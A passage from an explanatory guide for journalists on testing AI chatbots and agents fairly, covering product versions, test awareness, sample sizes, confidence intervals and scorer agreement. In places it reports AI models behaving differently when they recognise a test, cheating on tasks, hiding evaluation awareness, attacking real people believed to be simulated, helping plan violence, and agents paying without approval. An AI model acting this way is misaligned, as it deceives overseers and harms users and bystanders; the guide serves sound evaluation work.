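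The figures for the apps themselves still hold, whatever caused them. A newspaper could report that the simulated user got harmful content from the free Gemini app in two out of three attempts. But it would need to test the same model through both routes before praising or blaming the app's safeguards.

A study that used only APIs would have left out Meta AI. The table shows Meta AI's low figure but not the drawback that came with it, which is that Meta's filter blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and then locked the account for 24 hours.

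The date of a test matters as much as the route. Partway through the audit, Google released a new Gemini model, and the researchers repeated all the API tests on it. The overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%, but the results for individual topics changed a lot. Attempts to get self-harm content succeeded 10 of 12 times on the old model and 4 of 12 on the new one, while attempts to get material for bullying children went from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These are small numbers, but if a campaign group had praised Gemini for resisting bullying requests, its claim would have been out of date within weeks.

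### What to write down

A configuration record lets readers and the company see exactly which product the tester used. Keeping one takes no technical skill, but the tester has to remember to fill it in before the first run and check it after the last.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | The model name on the screen at the start and end of each run, with the date and time | ChatGPT sometimes switched models in mid-conversation |
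| Route | App, website or API, and any broker | Each can have its own model and filters |
| Account | Free or paid, new or in regular use | Paying users often get other models |
| Stated age | The birth date the tester entered | Teenagers' accounts get stricter settings |
| Country and language | Where the tester was, and the language of the requests | Attempts on the newer Gemini model succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French |
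| Memory | On or off, and what the account had discussed before | Earlier conversations can shape later answers |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could reach, and which actions needed approval | They limit the harm the agent can do |
| Settings | The defaults, and every setting the tester changed | Most users probably never change them |

Some of these items are hard to determine, such as whether an account has the adult or teenage settings. None of the four companies in the McGill audit verifies age at sign-up, but in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long the account has existed and the hours of use. When the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the teenage settings. A 40-year-old reporter with a new account may therefore be testing the version for teenagers, and should check for a notice saying so before starting.

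Memory can also affect results. All four apps can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and some don't let the user turn this off, so a refusal on Monday may affect the answer the same account gets on Tuesday. Steel and colleagues searched their transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, but memory can influence an answer without the transcript showing it. They could not open a new account for every run because companies demand phone numbers and check devices to prevent this. A newsroom with only 20 runs can turn memory off where the product allows it and, where it doesn't, spread the runs over several colleagues' accounts.

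The record can fit in a box under the article. For a shopping agent, it might state that a reporter in Leeds used the website on 3 November with a two-month-old paid account, a stated age of 34, requests in English and memory off. It might also state that the agent had access to the browser and a payment card with a £50 limit, that the reporter left the default purchase approval on, and that the screen showed the same model name throughout. The tester cannot verify that name, but a screenshot makes it hard for the company to deny later that it was displayed.

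### Full Fact and the "developer channel"

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact publicly faced the problem of which version to test. In February 2026 its reporters began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims they were checking. They asked a neutral question just before publishing each fact check and repeated it afterwards. Over five months they listed 39 major errors. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

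Full Fact ran all its tests through the API. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical consumer ChatGPT experience. Google objected that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models" through a channel most people don't use, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. Full Fact said it sampled three Gemini models because it can't tell which version people are using in apps or online. Google made the same complaint about older models in response to *Killer Apps*, a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

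Google's point about the models' age is partly right. Gemini appears in 24 of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list, and 15 of those involve only the older 2.5 models. The other nine involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's most recent generation.

Google's retest is much weaker evidence than it seems. The company ran it after Full Fact contacted it, when the charity's fact checks were already online. Full Fact had found that chatbots in some cases gave corrected answers once its articles were online, often citing them. So the website may have got the answers right because Full Fact had published its fact checks. The original test measured what a chatbot tells people while a false claim is spreading and nobody has debunked it, and Google can't recreate those conditions later.

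OpenAI's second objection was that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. The test isn't unfair, since people do paste links into chatbots, but the objection is a good one because an error may come from failing to open the post rather than from misjudging the picture. Testers can distinguish the two by asking each question once with the link and once with the file.

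Full Fact is right that users can't tell which version they are getting, and the companies are largely to blame. Steel and colleagues found that for three of their four products, the public can't determine what protection, if any, sits between the user and the model. A company that doesn't disclose this is in a poor position to complain that someone tested the wrong version. This uncertainty is a reason to test the app itself. A reporter who types a question into the ordinary Gemini website gets the version Google is giving the public that day, and can report the answer without knowing the version's name. Kirgis and colleagues, whose 2026 study Steel and colleagues cite, compared the same model through its API and its chat interface. They found large differences in behaviour and concluded that API tests alone can't show a chatbot's real-world effect.

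The API is still the right route for testing claims about the many products that smaller companies build on it. It is also cheap. The McGill team spent about $42 on outside API fees for the whole audit. A fact-checking group could put every question through the API and, within the hour, type the ones that produced errors into the free apps. It could also try a sample of the questions the API had answered correctly, to catch mistakes that only the apps make. This approach would have answered most of OpenAI's and Google's objections.

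### Amazon's 80% and Amazon's 99%

Companies also object to testers who leave a product on its default settings. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default settings to test Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police forces. The ACLU spent $12.33 to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested.

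Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and reports only matches above a threshold. The ACLU had left the threshold at the default, 80%. Amazon answered that 80% was fine for spotting a chair or a hot dog, but that police should use a much higher threshold. It first recommended 95%, then 99%. Amazon ran its own test at 99%, with a far larger collection of faces, and reported no false matches.

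Both results can be true, because the ACLU tested the software with its default settings and Amazon tested it with the settings it recommended to police. Which result mattered more depended on how police used the software. Early in 2019 Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, did not set a threshold. That weakened Amazon's defence, though the office also said that its investigators reviewed possible matches themselves.

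The ACLU could have weakened the objection with almost no extra work. Rekognition gives each match a score, so the ACLU could have counted how many of the 28 false matches remained at thresholds of 95% and 99%, and published all the figures together. If some had remained, Amazon would have had very little to object to. If none had, the ACLU could still have told a good story about how Amazon shipped Rekognition with the threshold set at 80%, leaving users to prevent false matches of members of Congress by raising it.

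A company may likewise recommend that users set its agent to ask before every purchase, but ship it with that setting off. The tester should run the default first, since most customers have it, then the recommended setting, and report both. Where the recommendation appears also matters, because nearly everyone sees advice on the sign-up screen but hardly any consumers see advice in the developers' documentation.

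### Ordinary accounts instead of press access

Consumer Reports buys its test cars from dealers without telling them who the buyer is, and the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest buys most of its samples anonymously in shops. A manufacturer that knows a sample is going to a tester can pick a good one or tune it. Readers couldn't rule this out even if it never happened, and the tester would owe the company a favour for supplying the sample.

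For AI products, the equivalent is an ordinary account that a reporter opens on the public website and pays for at the public price. A company that provides a press account, early access or free credits knows who the tester is. It can then change the product for that tester far more easily than a carmaker can tune an engine, because the model runs on the company's servers and the company already serves different models to different accounts. Testers who use a press account can't rule this out, even if they don't suspect the company of doing it.

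Sometimes testers can't buy the ordinary version because the product hasn't been released. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible, and much of the assessment relied on information from the company. METR discloses at the start of its summary that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text. Few newspapers could accept letting a company edit their text, but METR's readers at least know about the arrangement.

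Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes much further, arguing that outside testers need the same access as a company's employees because some of the worst risks arise inside the company, long before release. The argument is persuasive for those risks, although Apollo is working to become such an evaluator. It has little bearing on whether a shopping agent overspends for customers, and employee access might even obscure that. A journalist who has accepted special access for some other reason can repeat the important runs on an ordinary account and publish any difference.

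### Agents that recognise a test

An anonymous account hides the tester from the company, but the agent may still recognise the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

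*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 2 December, warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

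The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or acted differently. A model that considers this in nearly every test run may well do so in real use too, in which case the thought does little to distinguish tests from real use.

Searching the transcript for suspicion also won't settle whether the model recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy research group IAPS, cites earlier tests by the British institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Most consumer apps show the user little or none of the model's full reasoning.

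Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, which is what matters for a published test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a programming task that offered an easy way to cheat, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Fable 5.2's.

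*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and a false description of the purpose pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. An agent that misreads a strange scenario as, say, a test of persistence may push through a warning that it would respect in real work. A company could therefore argue, sometimes correctly, that an outside test made its product look worse than it is.

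A company could not fairly dismiss every failure that way. During a security test at the British institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. An agent that can mistake real people for simulated ones is dangerous even if its maker calls the occasion a test. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less trust, because Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when its instructions included a line identifying the task as a test.

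Outside testers can't inspect the model's internals, but they can make the scenario resemble ordinary use. De Leon's request for a restaurant table was a real errand on a real website, so an agent had little reason to suspect a test. An inbox with five emails, one of which contains a bank password, is much easier to recognize as a test. Testers can paste a description of the scenario into a separate chat and ask the model whether it looks like a test and which details give it away. Asking makes a yes more likely, so the details are more useful than the yes-or-no answer. If a realistic test would put strangers at risk, colleagues who have agreed to take part can take their place.

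The tester can copy peralice's comparison, in which half the runs include a line stating that this is a test and the other half are identical without it. If the agent behaves much better with the line, the article should report both failure rates, and the rate without the line is probably closer to what customers get. If the rates match, recognising the test may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the test every time. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest adding a third version that states the test's purpose, since a failure that disappears there may have come from a misunderstanding.

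Evidence from outside the test helps most with that last doubt. Before publishing, a newsroom can ask readers whether the agent has done the same thing to them, and check their screenshots and receipts. A few genuine cases won't show how often it happens, but the company will find it hard to blame them on the test.

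## How many runs, what comparison and who scores

On 20 April 1988, drivers took the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-roader, through a test course 46 times without tipping it. On the 47th run it tipped onto two wheels. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, then rated the car "Not Acceptable", and people argued for years about whether it had found a hazard or had repeated the test until the car tipped. Anyone who tests an AI agent can face the same argument, and can avoid it by deciding before the test how many runs to do, what to compare them with and who will score them.

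### Forty-seven runs, then a new course

The course, which Consumers Union had used since 1973, imitated an emergency in which a driver swerves left around an obstacle, then immediately back to avoid oncoming traffic. The Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, described each run in its ruling on Suzuki's lawsuit over the test, *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2002).

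Kevin Sheehan, a test driver, did 16 runs in the Samurai at speeds reaching over 50 miles an hour and noted that it "never felt like it would tip over". Rick Small did another 21 runs and rated it above the three other vehicles tested that day. A former employee later testified that Irwin Landau, the editor writing the article, told Sheehan, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." David Pittle, the technical director, who was not a test driver, then drove the Samurai. It tipped on his tenth run, and an onlooker yelled "yeah!"

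Robert Knoll, the head of car testing, then redesigned the course to reproduce what had happened to Pittle, shortening the distance for the first lane change and moving the obstacle three feet to the left. On the new course, Fred Wood tipped the Samurai on his 15th run and Small tipped it on his second. In another session in May, Small tipped it on his fifth run and Wood tipped it on his second. None of the other vehicles tipped.

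Consumers Union's defenders can say that it found a rare failure by accident, worked out the cause and built a test that reproduced the failure more reliably, as engineers routinely do. Pittle may also have been a better stand-in for an ordinary buyer than the two professionals were. Suzuki says the testers wanted a rollover, didn't get one on their standard course and changed the course until they did. The court thought a jury could reasonably believe Suzuki's account, but took no view on whether it should. The court also noted that the record doesn't show whether Pittle had planned ten runs or stopped because the car tipped.

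The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, said that such procedures "do not provide for repeatable, reproducible results" because they depended on the driver's skill and influence. It thought the right driver could probably make any light utility vehicle roll over. Consumers Union replied that no other vehicle had done so in ten years of its tests, and that NHTSA had not tested the idea. That is a decent answer to the claim about other vehicles, but it does not answer the objection that the results depended on the driver. Suzuki also complained that the testers had fitted no instruments to record the steering, which would have shown whether each driver turned the wheel the same way.

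The comparison with other vehicles was weaker than it looked. If each driver stopped when the Samurai tipped, it tipped in 4 of 24 runs on the new course, or one in six. The Ninth Circuit mentions four runs by one rival, the Isuzu Trooper II, which hit cones in three. A car with the Samurai's tipping rate would get through four runs without tipping almost half the time. Those four runs are therefore little evidence that the Trooper was safer, and the testers should have given it as many runs as the Samurai.

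### The arithmetic of rare failures

The 37 clean runs by Sheehan and Small don't contradict Pittle's tip-up. If the car tipped once in 50 runs on average, each run would have a 98% chance of being clean, and the chance of 37 clean runs in a row would be 47% (0.98^37).

In general, if a failure has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing at least one in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

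The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a product that never failed in testing. After n runs without a failure, the limit is the failure rate p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small numbers of runs, so the last column of this table gives exact figures.

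| Runs | Chance of at least one failure, if the true rate is 5% | Highest rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 30 | 79% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 2.5% |

An agent that fails one time in four can still get through ten runs without failing, so a reporter who tries it ten times and sees nothing wrong may be mistaken in calling it safe.

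When there are some failures, the tester needs a range around the observed rate. The version in most textbooks works badly for rare events. With no failures at all, it gives a range from zero to zero, as if ten clean runs had proved the product perfect. The American statistician Edwin Wilson published a better one in 1927. If p is now the observed failure rate, n the number of runs and z is 1.96, then

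centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width. Over many tests, about 95% of intervals made this way contain the true rate. Free online calculators can calculate the interval, so a reporter only needs to count the runs and failures correctly.

### A shopping agent that should ask first

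Suppose a consumer group tests a shopping agent that has been told to ask before paying. The group writes 12 tasks, such as replacing a kettle or reordering printer ink, and runs each one ten times. The agent pays without asking in 6 of the 120 runs, which is a rate of 5%, with a Wilson interval of about 2% to 10%.

That interval assumes 120 independent runs, like 120 tosses of a coin. But the ten runs of the kettle task are not independent, because they share a shop, wording and price. If something about the task confuses the agent, it may do so in most of the ten.

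The interval is a fair guide if the six failures come from six different tasks. But if all six come from the kettle task, the agent failed in 6 of its 10 runs there and in none of the other 110, so "The agent buys without asking 5% of the time" describes the results poorly. The group has found one task that the agent fails more often than not, and should look at the kettle shop's checkout page before writing anything.

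It has also learned much less about shopping in general. Calculating the margin of error from the differences between tasks makes it two and a half times as large, about what 19 independent runs would have given. The rate for similar tasks could be anywhere from almost zero to about 16%. Only one of the 12 tasks caused trouble, and by Wilson's formula, the share of similar tasks that would do so could be anywhere from 1% to 35%.

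NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes how well a system does on the questions in a test from how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Testers often confuse these two measures, which need different margins of error. In the kettle case, the rate for the 12 tasks is fairly precise, roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, but the rate for shopping tasks in general is very uncertain. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the larger population.

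Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also treats test questions as a sample from an unseen population. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how test conditions change chatbots' answers, used statistics that account for the relationship between repeated runs of the same prompt. A newsroom can skip the statistics if it publishes the number of failures for each task. Readers can then see, for example, that one task produced all six failures and the other eleven produced none.

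To support a claim about shopping in general, adding tasks helps more than repeating them. With money for 120 runs, 40 tasks run three times each would give better evidence than 12 tasks run ten times each. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why some repetition is still necessary. Two agents can have the same average score even if one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails on different ones each time. Users can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it gets wrong, but they can't do this with the second because its failures are unpredictable.

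The tasks also have to resemble what people buy. If the group picked twelve tasks because they looked likely to cause trouble, the result is a failure rate for troublesome tasks, and no formula can convert it into a rate for everyday shopping.

### Six failures against twelve

Suppose a rival agent does the same 12 tasks, ten runs each, and buys without asking 12 times, twice as often as the first agent. A journalist might be tempted to write the headline "twice as likely to spend your money without asking".

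If the two agents were equally likely to fail, chance would decide which one each of the 18 failures belonged to, as in 18 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would come up about 24% of the time. The rival's failure rate is 5 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 points higher to nearly 2 points lower. This test doesn't settle which agent is worse, but the rival may well be, so it would be odd to tell readers that the two are equal.

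The group would need about 430 independent runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 5% and 10%. It would need more if failures cluster in particular tasks. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that for many measures even five to ten responses per item are too few for reliable significance tests.

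Few campaign groups can afford that. They can improve the comparison by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing results task by task, which removes differences in difficulty. They can also drop the ranking and report that both agents sometimes paid without permission, which is true and enough to warn customers. If one agent had failed 6 times and the other 40, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the group could publish the ranking if the failures were spread over many tasks.

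### Deciding when to stop

If an agent fails 5% of the time, a reporter who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. If five reporters each try it 20 times, the chance that at least one of them sees a failure is over 99%. The newsroom can publish a screenshot of a failure as an example of what can happen, as long as the article says that the reporters made 100 attempts.

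Stopping at the first failure tends to inflate the reported failure rate, even when testers count every run. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and many reporters each run it until it fails once. One gets a failure on the second run and reports 50%, while another needs 14 runs and reports 7%. Their reported rates average about 26%. A tester who wants to publish a rate should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and finish them all, even if the third run produces a newsworthy failure. A tester who only wants to show that a failure can happen can stop at the first one.

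Official guidance on these matters is growing, but it is mostly meant for engineers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff who run automated tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. Comments on that draft closed in October. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the January draft and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the tests journalists mostly run.

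Several rules from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still apply here. The network lets testers adjust their prompts as they go, but tells them to use separate material for the results they report. It lists ignoring this rule among the most common and consequential mistakes. It also asks testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, and recommends preregistration, which means settling the method and aims before collecting any data.

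Under the separation rule, Knoll could still have redesigned the course in the Samurai test as he liked. Consumers Union would have counted the 47 runs on the old course as exploration and reported in its article that one of them ended in a tip-up. Before driving on the new course, it would have set the same number of runs for every vehicle, and it would have completed them all even after a tip-up. If the Samurai had still tipped and the others hadn't, Suzuki would have had trouble calling the test rigged.

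A newsroom can do the same with an agent. For the first few days, reporters try whatever they like and keep notes. They then write a one-page plan listing the tasks, the number of runs, the settings, the definition of a failure and the claim being tested, and email it to an editor to record the date. Results from the first few days don't count toward the failure rate. If the company locks the account after 70 of the 120 planned runs, or the editor halts the test because the agent does something dangerous, the article reports both the planned and the completed number of runs.

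### What 720 responses can support

For *Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate published with CNN in March 2026, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten popular chatbots for help that would be useful in planning a violent attack. They used 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The study analysed 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot, with four from each chatbot for each scenario.

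The scorers looked for assistance, refusal, discouragement and encouragement. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* reports that discouragement meant recognising violent intent and warning the user about safety, morality or the law. The categories overlap. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses but refused in only 68%, so it must sometimes have warned the user without refusing. A reader who adds the categories together, or treats "did not discourage" as "helped", will misread the results.

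On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. The exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI. Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence in seven cases, according to the Center's summary, reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

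The table gives two Wilson intervals for the main figures. One treats the 72 responses as independent. The other assumes the worst case, in which all four responses to a scenario always have the same result, leaving only 18 independent results.

| Reported result | Interval with 72 independent responses | Interval with only 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity helped in 100% | 95–100% | 82–100% |
| Meta AI helped in 97% | 90–99% | 78–100% |
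| Claude refused in 68% | 57–78% | 45–85% |
| Claude discouraged in 76% | 65–85% | 53–90% |
| Character.AI encouraged in 7 of 72 (10%) | 5–19% | 3–31% |

The contrast between Claude and Perplexity holds even in the worst case, but the order of Perplexity and Meta AI does not, because it depends on two responses. A chatbot that helped in about half of its responses has a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way even on the generous assumption, so the number of chatbots above 50% could change by one or two if the Center repeated the test. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. This criticism is fair for the ranking of chatbots with similar scores, but too harsh for the main finding that many popular chatbots helped most of the time in these scenarios.

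None of the intervals accounts for how the scenarios were chosen. The 18 scenarios were the Center's own, not a random sample of what troubled teenagers type. The results therefore support the claim "helped in three-quarters of our tests" but not "helps three-quarters of would-be attackers", which would need evidence that nobody has.

Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced newer models since the tests. That matters to a parent choosing a chatbot today, but it does not change what the older models did in December. Newer models also aren't always safer. The Center had earlier put a list of questions to ChatGPT through accounts posing as 13-year-olds and found harmful content in 43% of responses. When it put the same questions to the newer GPT-5, the figure was 53%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). Whether this shows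 that GPT-5 was worse depends on the number of responses. A 10-point gap could easily be chance with 120 responses from each model, but not with 1,200. Google and OpenAI could answer the charge properly by running the 18 scenarios several times each on their current models and publishing every result.

Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers saying so, but a disclaimer doesn't change what the character told a user who claimed to be 13. A stronger objection is that the researchers tested only one character, as Gizmodo noted. Character.AI hosts a huge number of characters, and 72 responses from one of them are very weak evidence about the rest. The Center needed to test several characters, chosen by a rule such as the most popular ones open to teenagers.

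In November 2026, US government watchdogs prompted the four most-used AI platforms, and all four produced proposals for a terrorist attack, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. This demonstrates that the platforms can produce such proposals. It needs no confidence interval, and nobody should quote it as a 100% failure rate.

### Bloomberg's thousand rankings

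In March 2024 Bloomberg tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, ranked job applicants differently depending on their names. For each of four jobs, its reporters made eight nearly identical résumés and gave them names typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They shuffled the résumés and asked the model to rank the candidates, repeating this 1,000 times for each job. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination.

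Bloomberg's comparison was well designed. Little changed except the names, and shuffling meant that no group gained from being at the top of the list. With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, a fair sorter should put each group first about 125 times, with some variation by chance. Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* pointed out that Bloomberg had not tested whether the gaps between groups were larger than chance would produce.

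The four-fifths rule, a common American benchmark, makes this worse. It raises a warning when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. In 1,000 fair rankings of eight groups, the unluckiest group typically comes first about 109 times and the luckiest about 141 times, a ratio of 77%, so a fair sorter would fail the rule more often than not. Employers apply the rule to two or three groups with large differences. With eight groups and a 12.5% selection rate, it needs many more than 1,000 rankings to be reliable.

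Lerner reanalysed the figures Bloomberg had put online. For GPT-3.5, the differences were statistically significant for financial analysts and HR specialists but not for software engineers or retail managers. For GPT-4, they were not significant for any of the four jobs, though HR specialists came close. These results don't support the subtitle of Lerner's article, "ChatGPT isn't racist", or its claim that the data held no evidence of racial bias, because two of the GPT-3.5 differences were far larger than chance would explain. A result that isn't significant also doesn't prove fairness. According to a footnote in the article, 10,000 rankings might have shown a bias that 1,000 did not. Lerner's company was not neutral, since it sells interview practice to engineers and used the article to argue that AI is bad at judging résumés.

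Bloomberg's figures for the software job are hard to reconcile with Lerner's result. Bloomberg said that Black women came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-placed group, which puts that group at about 17%. If these figures come from 1,000 rankings, chance would produce such an uneven result less than one time in 20. Yet Lerner tested the same job under GPT-3.5 and found nothing unusual. The two sides were probably not using the same counts. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because Bloomberg published its data.

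For each job, the thousand rankings also all used the same job description and the same eight résumés. They measure the effect of names on those résumés very precisely but give little evidence about other résumés. The University of Washington (2024) criticised earlier hiring tests for the same problem, as some had used a single résumé or four job listings. A later experiment, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, varied the résumés too. Its researchers gave five models about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. The models favoured women and put Black men at a disadvantage. So Bloomberg was right that names could affect the rankings, but its findings about who lost out in which job were much less certain.

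### Who scores the runs

All of these calculations depend on everyone agreeing what counts as a failure. In the shopping test, that is harder than it first seems because some transcripts show borderline cases. In one run, the agent gets approval for a £30 kettle and buys one for £38. In another, it asks "Shall I go ahead?" and pays without waiting for an answer. In a third, it starts a free trial that will charge the card in a month.

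The group has to write the rule before the counted runs begin. It might define an unapproved purchase as any order or subscription the agent starts before the tester has said yes to that item at that total price. All three cases would then be failures. The group can check whether the rule works by applying it to a few transcripts from the exploration stage. If an unforeseen case turns up later, the scorers should settle it without knowing which product it came from, apply the decision to every run and tell readers about it.

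Two people should then score each transcript without knowing which product produced it or how the other person scored it. Someone else can remove product names and logos, although a chatbot's style may still give it away. The reporter who designed the test shouldn't score the transcripts if the newsroom can avoid it. Consumers Union's staff cheered when the Samurai tipped, and people who are hoping for a result shouldn't judge borderline cases.

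Simple agreement between scorers can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each scorer finds six unapproved purchases in the 120 transcripts, but they agree on only three of them. They still agree on 114 transcripts, or 95%, because nearly all the runs were uneventful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

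If two scorers each marked six of the 120 transcripts as failures at random, they would agree on 90.5% of the transcripts on average. These scorers agreed on 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That is poor for a published accusation. The number of failures could be three if both scorers have to agree, or nine if either is enough. The scoring rule probably needs rewriting, and both scorers should then rescore every transcript. With three or more scorers, testers can use Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if some scores are missing. *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from the software vendor Arize, explains both measures.

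A third person can decide the cases that remain in dispute. The article should include the number of disagreements and, if the headline depends on them, both counts.

Many testers now use an AI model as the scorer, as the McGill researchers did, to avoid reading thousands of conversations themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to check these scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to keep the scorer's own logs. Arize recommends first measuring how well people agree with each other, which makes sense because an AI scorer can't match human judgement if the humans disagree. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found that AI scorers' verdicts depend on the order of the answers and on which other answers are in the same batch. Its remedy is to shuffle the answers, score them several times and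 average the results.

Rare failures are also difficult for AI scorers to count accurately. A scorer that catches all six unapproved purchases but wrongly flags 5% of the 114 clean runs will report about 12 failures, twice the true number, even though it is about 95% accurate. A person must therefore read every transcript it flags. Reading a sample of the others can still miss about as many failures as the scorer caught. If a reporter reads 60 unflagged transcripts and finds no failures, up to 5% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one. With only 120 transcripts, two people can read them all.

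## Keeping records that others can check

Anyone who doubts a published test can check it in three ways, all of which people call reproducibility. Re-scoring means working out the result again from the original records. Repetition means running the test again with the same scenarios and, as nearly as possible, the same product. A fresh test looks for the same behaviour by a different method. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another, and in one American case the checks gave conflicting results for a year.

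### Twelve car seats at the wrong speed

In January 2007 Consumer Reports published crash tests of 12 infant seats that clip into a base. It had hired an outside laboratory to test them at the speeds the US government uses for cars, 35 miles an hour from the front and 38 from the side. Eight seats failed the side test, and four of those came off their bases, according to the car-buying site Edmunds.

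A few days before publishing, the magazine's staff had shown the results to the road safety agency NHTSA and given it the test data. The agency's engineers worked out from the data that the side test had been far too violent. When one car hits another at 38 miles an hour, the struck car does not move off at 38. If the two weigh the same and move off together, momentum is conserved, so

m × 38 = 2m × u, which gives u = 19 miles an hour

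The laboratory had strapped the seats to a sled that stood in for the struck car, so the sled needed to reach only about 18 or 19 miles an hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) reports that it went about twice as fast, giving it four times the energy, and that NHTSA's head compared the test to a car hitting the side at 70 to 80 miles an hour.

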